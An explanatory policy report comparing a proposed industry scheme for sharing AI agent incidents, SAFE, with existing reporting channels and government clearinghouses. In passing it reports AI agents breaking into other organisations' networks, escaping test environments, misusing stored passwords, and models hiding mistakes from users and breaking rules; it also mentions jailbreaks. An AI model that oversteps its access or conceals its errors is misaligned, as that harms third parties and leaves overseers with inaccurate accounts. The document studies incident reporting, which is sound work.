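In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury and other agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry, which launched in July as Gold Eagle (Mayer Brown, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services would use it to share the vulnerabilities they had found and avoid repeating one another's work. A month later CISA described a much smaller role for Gold Eagle. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) explains that it would now sort reports and remove duplicates before passing them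 to an existing platform for coordinating vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle overlaps far more with Akrites than with SAFE.

In November the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These reports would come from the victims of the attacks, so they would again mostly concern somebody else's agent.

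Judging by the descriptions so far, the AI-ISAC would therefore complement SAFE more than duplicate it. The AI-ISAC could warn other infrastructure operators within hours if a criminal's agent attacked a power company, while SAFE would be better suited to studying why the company's own agent had strayed into a supplier's network. The two would overlap on flaws in models, and also on incidents, since Nextgov/FCW expects the government's centre to handle "incident reports tied to AI systems".

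Companies might be less frank with a centre run by the government. For years they could discuss incidents with officials in a federal council that gave participants liability protection, but the Department of Homeland Security has replaced it with one that does not. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes its security chief, Errol Weiss, as saying that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly. But a federal centre could combine companies' reports with secret intelligence about foreign attackers, which SAFE would not have.

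If the AI-ISAC opens, SAFE could send it the signs of attack that other defenders need and withhold the member's name and the account of what went wrong inside the company. Each member would have to agree to this when it joined, because a company that chose a private exchange might object to finding its incident in a government database.

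## How SAFE compares with existing channels for AI incidents

Organisations already had several places to report AI incidents when the alliance proposed SAFE. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop in May, McGregor (2026) counted about 23 bodies working on incident reporting and about seven more that deal specifically with AI or algorithms. The Linux Foundation claims only that no framework of SAFE's kind was "broadly adopted", not that none existed.

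The foundation's announcement cites NASA's aviation system but none of the AI channels. The drafters almost certainly knew about those channels, because NIST's programme for the workshop lists staff from Hugging Face and CrowdStrike alongside the heads of the AI Incident Database and the Frontier Model Forum, and two people from MITRE.

### Confidential exchange among companies

The Frontier Model Forum has six members taking part in its exchange: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes a voluntary arrangement open only to members. They can share three kinds of information:

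- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or acting autonomously

If Anthropic found a jailbreak that probably worked on its rivals' models too, it could warn them before publishing. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety or security. Members may use a shared jailbreak to test their own safeguards, for example, but not to make a more popular chatbot.

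The Frontier Model Forum says in its early 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it doesn't say how many. The May brief credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

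The agreement covers part of what SAFE is meant to cover. The discovery that a model could break out of a test network and hack a third party would fit under the "dangerous capabilities" heading. A badly configured test environment, or a warning that one team failed to pass to another, doesn't fit well under any of the three headings, and near misses have no separate heading.

The events of July 2026 were a fair test of the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been parties to it for 16 months, and OpenAI had seen an agent using the internet improperly in late May. Yet Anthropic began checking its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may have made an undisclosed report to the forum, but if so, it does not seem to have prompted Anthropic's search. Hugging Face was not a member, so the agreement gave it no right to a warning.

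MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative is closer to SAFE. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, launched it in October 2024 for reports of "attacks or accidents" involving AI (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report through a public website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of a trusted group, whose members receive anonymised data about other incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes access to this data as the reward for reporting.

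A MITRE incident report can record the AI components and users affected, the attacker, and how the incident was detected, according to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). The report format is based on STIX 2.1, a threat-intelligence format whose standard incident entry is little more than a placeholder, so MITRE had to work out how to describe an AI incident in STIX. SAFE could reuse that work. It is unclear from MITRE's launch material whether near misses count.

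MITRE has not published how many reports it has received. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reviews the wider project's progress and lists more than 20 new case studies, more than 45 new attack techniques and a first rapid report on an emerging incident, but it doesn't mention the incident-sharing site. The site could still be busy, since a confidential scheme can receive many reports without saying much in public. But NASA publishes how many reports it receives without exposing any pilots, and a well-used AI scheme would have good reason to do the same.

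MITRE's initiative doesn't contradict the foundation's claim, because the claim includes the words "broadly adopted". But the initiative weakens the argument that companies keep their failures private because they have nowhere to report them. They have been able to use it for almost two years, and CrowdStrike, one of SAFE's drafters, helped set it up. Either companies don't report unless they have promised to, or they are too worried about the consequences. SAFE's reporting duty would address the first problem but not the second.

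The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sometimes mentioned alongside these schemes, writes guidance and does not collect incidents. AI News' *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* names Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic among its founding sponsors, which also included OpenAI. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced CoSAI's AI Incident Response Framework, which helps a company prepare for and handle its own incidents. In April 2026 CoSAI also published a paper on managing agents' identities and access. If SAFE found that agents kept misusing stored passwords, CoSAI would be a natural place to send that finding.

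### Public databases

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can now submit a report, human editors review it, and the public can read the result. The database also accepts reports of near harms. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026, but several reports can cover the same incident because each news article about it can count separately. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the number of incidents at 1,140 in mid-2025.

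In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor says that after eight years, companies have not contributed their own records as he had hoped, and he blames liability. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labelled as harms.

He thinks security data is politically easier to collect because companies and governments have shared vulnerabilities for decades. He therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and clearly label them as such. On this view, SAFE's drafters chose a good label. But in his May talk, McGregor reserved the term "security" for cases where the AI system is the target, and classed unintended harms as accidents. Under these categories, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was a security incident for Hugging Face but an accident for OpenAI. SAFE mostly needs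 accounts from OpenAI's side of such incidents, which McGregor found companies unwilling to write down.

NIST's *AI Incident Management* makes a similar distinction. The agency plans one set of guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction, and responders to an incident like July's would need both.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated service. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents that caused harm, hazards that plausibly could, and everything else. Out of about 1,000 events a day, they identify around ten incidents or hazards. The same page also gives an average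 of 30 a day, but ten fits better with the roughly 330 a month that Anti-Corruption Report found in 2025.

Near misses can count as hazards, but only if a journalist hears about them. OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that press and academic reports probably cover only a small subset of what happens. The OECD was developing a way for people to submit reports directly when it wrote that account.

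The monitor is also likely to split a slowly developing story into separate events, because it gathers articles about an event for only four days. OpenAI identified its models as the Hugging Face intruders five days after the victim's disclosure, so the monitor could easily have logged the two accounts as two incidents. A scheme for learning why agents escape depends largely on connecting such accounts.

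The OECD also contributed a common reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible questions to 29, seven of them mandatory. At the OECD's request, a standards committee is turning the form into an international standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris) describes a working draft with 36 items and a target date of October 2027. The draft counts near misses as incidents but does not cover who must report, when, or to whom, the questions SAFE's drafters spent most of their effort on. SAFE could use the standard's items to describe the system and the harm, and add its own for the agent's logs and permissions.

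| Channel | Who submits | What it records | Who can read it | Near misses | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members | No separate category | Regular sharing, but no figures |
| MITRE's initiative | Anyone | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems | Trusted members, in anonymised form | Not specified | No published figures |
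| CoSAI | Nobody; it publishes guidance | No incidents | Anyone can read the guidance | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from public sources | Harms and near harms | The public | Yes | 6,173 reports by May 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Incidents and hazards | The public | Yes, as hazards | About 330 a month in 2025 |
| SAFE as drafted | Members | Agent incidents, with technical evidence | SAFE's analysts; the public would see lessons and, when appropriate, members' preliminary reports | Some | None yet |

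### What SAFE would add

SAFE's most original feature is the duty to warn an affected organisation. A company can tell MITRE about an accident without telling the victim, and the forum's agreement serves only its members. Victims learn of an accident from the public databases only if they happen to read them. The victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so this duty would have been useful even if no analyst had studied the reports.

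Fixed deadlines and the duty to preserve evidence would also be new. The existing voluntary channels accept reports at any time. A news article about a break-in rarely includes the commands that the agent issued, and nobody can recover them years later if the operator has deleted its logs.

SAFE's promise to treat open and proprietary systems alike is less new. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor already record incidents regardless of how a developer licenses its model, and MITRE's terms exclude neither kind. The promise matters more in practice because SAFE would collect reports from operators. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a shop in another country ran a copy that got into a supplier's network, so the shop's report could be the only record of the incident.

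SAFE might also make reporting a little more confusing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that people often can't find the right channel, that channels use incompatible categories, and that the person who finds a flaw has to tell everyone who needs to know. With SAFE in place, a company whose agent went wrong might have to consider reporting to the model's developer, the harness supplier, MITRE and SAFE, as well as its regulators. SAFE could reduce this work by offering to forward the relevant parts of the company's report to the others.

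### OpenAI's published cases

A company can also publish reports of its own incidents. OpenAI released six cases on 16 September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. The headline of *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarizes them as models hiding mistakes and breaking rules. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. The missed warning in May had shown that the company needed such a process.

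OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company classed two as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By 16 October the total had reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

This set is broader in one respect than what SAFE would require. OpenAI published cases in which a model hid a mistake from the person using it, which would fall outside SAFE's main triggers because the model had not touched anyone else's systems. SAFE's members would also publish preliminary reports, within 30 days when appropriate, but probably only on incidents that met its triggers.

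The disadvantage is that OpenAI decides what counts as a case, how serious it is and which details to leave out. A reader can't tell whether the 19 cases came from 25 candidates or 2,500. The cluster in May and June might have occurred because the agents behaved worse in those months, or only because OpenAI searched those months' records more thoroughly.

The count can't show whether agents are becoming safer either. McGregor suggests measuring harm relative to exposure, as with accidents per mile driven. If the number of cases doubled while OpenAI's agents did four times as much work, the rate would halve. Only OpenAI has the figures to calculate this rate.

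*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends preserving evidence before a convenient explanation becomes the official one. A laboratory can get to its own logs fastest, but it also has a reputation to protect. An outside reviewer with the same access could check the stated cause and severity rating, and look for incidents that were wrongly left off the list.

Reviewers could do that by reading a random sample. If they drew 200 of the events that OpenAI's staff had flagged but not published, and none deserved publication, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all the flagged but unpublished events did. Preparing for a review can also uncover incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator.

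SAFE's analysts could question a member's explanation, but they would normally see only the incidents that the member had sent them. Finding unreported incidents is a job for an auditor, and some companies may soon have one independently of SAFE. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

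Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments publicised so far concern each company's own safeguards and do not appear to include sharing incident reports with other companies. The standards could still help SAFE if they required each company to keep a complete internal list of incidents, which an auditor could compare with what the company had reported.

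### SAFE's design against experience elsewhere

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. It covers AI systems that harm outsiders, so most of it applies to the incidents that prompted SAFE, but it excludes attacks by outsiders on AI systems.

Some of SAFE's choices look good by this comparison. Wei and Heim suggest that organisations could report severe incidents soon after discovery and add investigation results later, much as SAFE's initial report and later updates would allow. They also show how a loophole can undermine a reporting rule. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then didn't disclose these thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that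 closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. SAFE closes a similar loophole in advance by not excusing agents that believed they were in a simulation.

Near misses are more difficult to handle because there can be so many of them. In one hospital study that the paper cites, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If that ratio held for AI agents, a company with two harmful incidents a year could have 600 near misses. Reporting them all would provide a lot of useful evidence but also require a lot of paperwork.

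In a brief published before SAFE, the Frontier Model Forum argued that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting, and that broad mandatory triggers can discourage people from sharing early warnings. Wei and Heim think either approach can work as long as nobody is punished for reporting. They object more firmly to vague definitions, which let companies avoid reporting and make the reports they do file hard to learn from. If SAFE's drafters can't define "certain near misses" more precisely, they would do better to make these reports voluntary at first.

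The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. SAFE, by contrast, would use the same process for incidents involving a laboratory's test of an unreleased model and a bank's customer-service agent. One exchange can handle both, but it should probably use different forms, because only the laboratory has removed safeguards on purpose.

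The paper's most worrying comparison for SAFE is with the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a copy of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA ran both, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies (less than 3%) took part in the railway version. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI is similar enough to aviation to repeat aviation's success. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models, and AI's harms spread across many industries. Some of aviation's other reporting programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. The FAA won support partly by involving the industry early in the design. SAFE's public comment period is an attempt to do the same.

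Compulsory reporting would solve the membership problem. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. The agency could demand information and order all relevant providers to change their security practices, whereas SAFE could only recommend such changes. However, companies would be more guarded with an agency that had those powers, so a compulsory regime would probably get more reports, but less candid ones.

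Neither approach specifies when one country should tell another about an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding which incidents need international coordination, and proposed a common framework. The published accounts of SAFE don't include such criteria either. A warning to the affected organisation may be enough when the victim is a delivery firm, but when an American company's agent has entered an Australian government website, the two governments also need to talk.

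### Reaching OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

All three developers missing from the alliance belong to the Frontier Model Forum and helped found CoSAI. The people who would have to cooperate already meet through these groups, since Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the forum and the alliance, and Nvidia works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in CoSAI. The forum also plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to make its methods compatible with new incident-reporting schemes where appropriate.

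The forum could not pass its files to SAFE, because its members shared them for limited uses and with a limited audience. The files also leave out much of what SAFE wants to know about failed safeguards. But a developer could write a SAFE report and have the forum remove the company's name and send the lesson on to SAFE. Without the logs, SAFE's analysts couldn't check the developer's explanation, so this would be a poor substitute for membership. It would still be a reasonable first step for a company that is willing to share what went wrong but objects to the alliance's campaign for open models.

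Sending lessons in the other direction would be much easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could adopt SAFE's published tests and settings without joining anything, and CoSAI could build them into its guidance.
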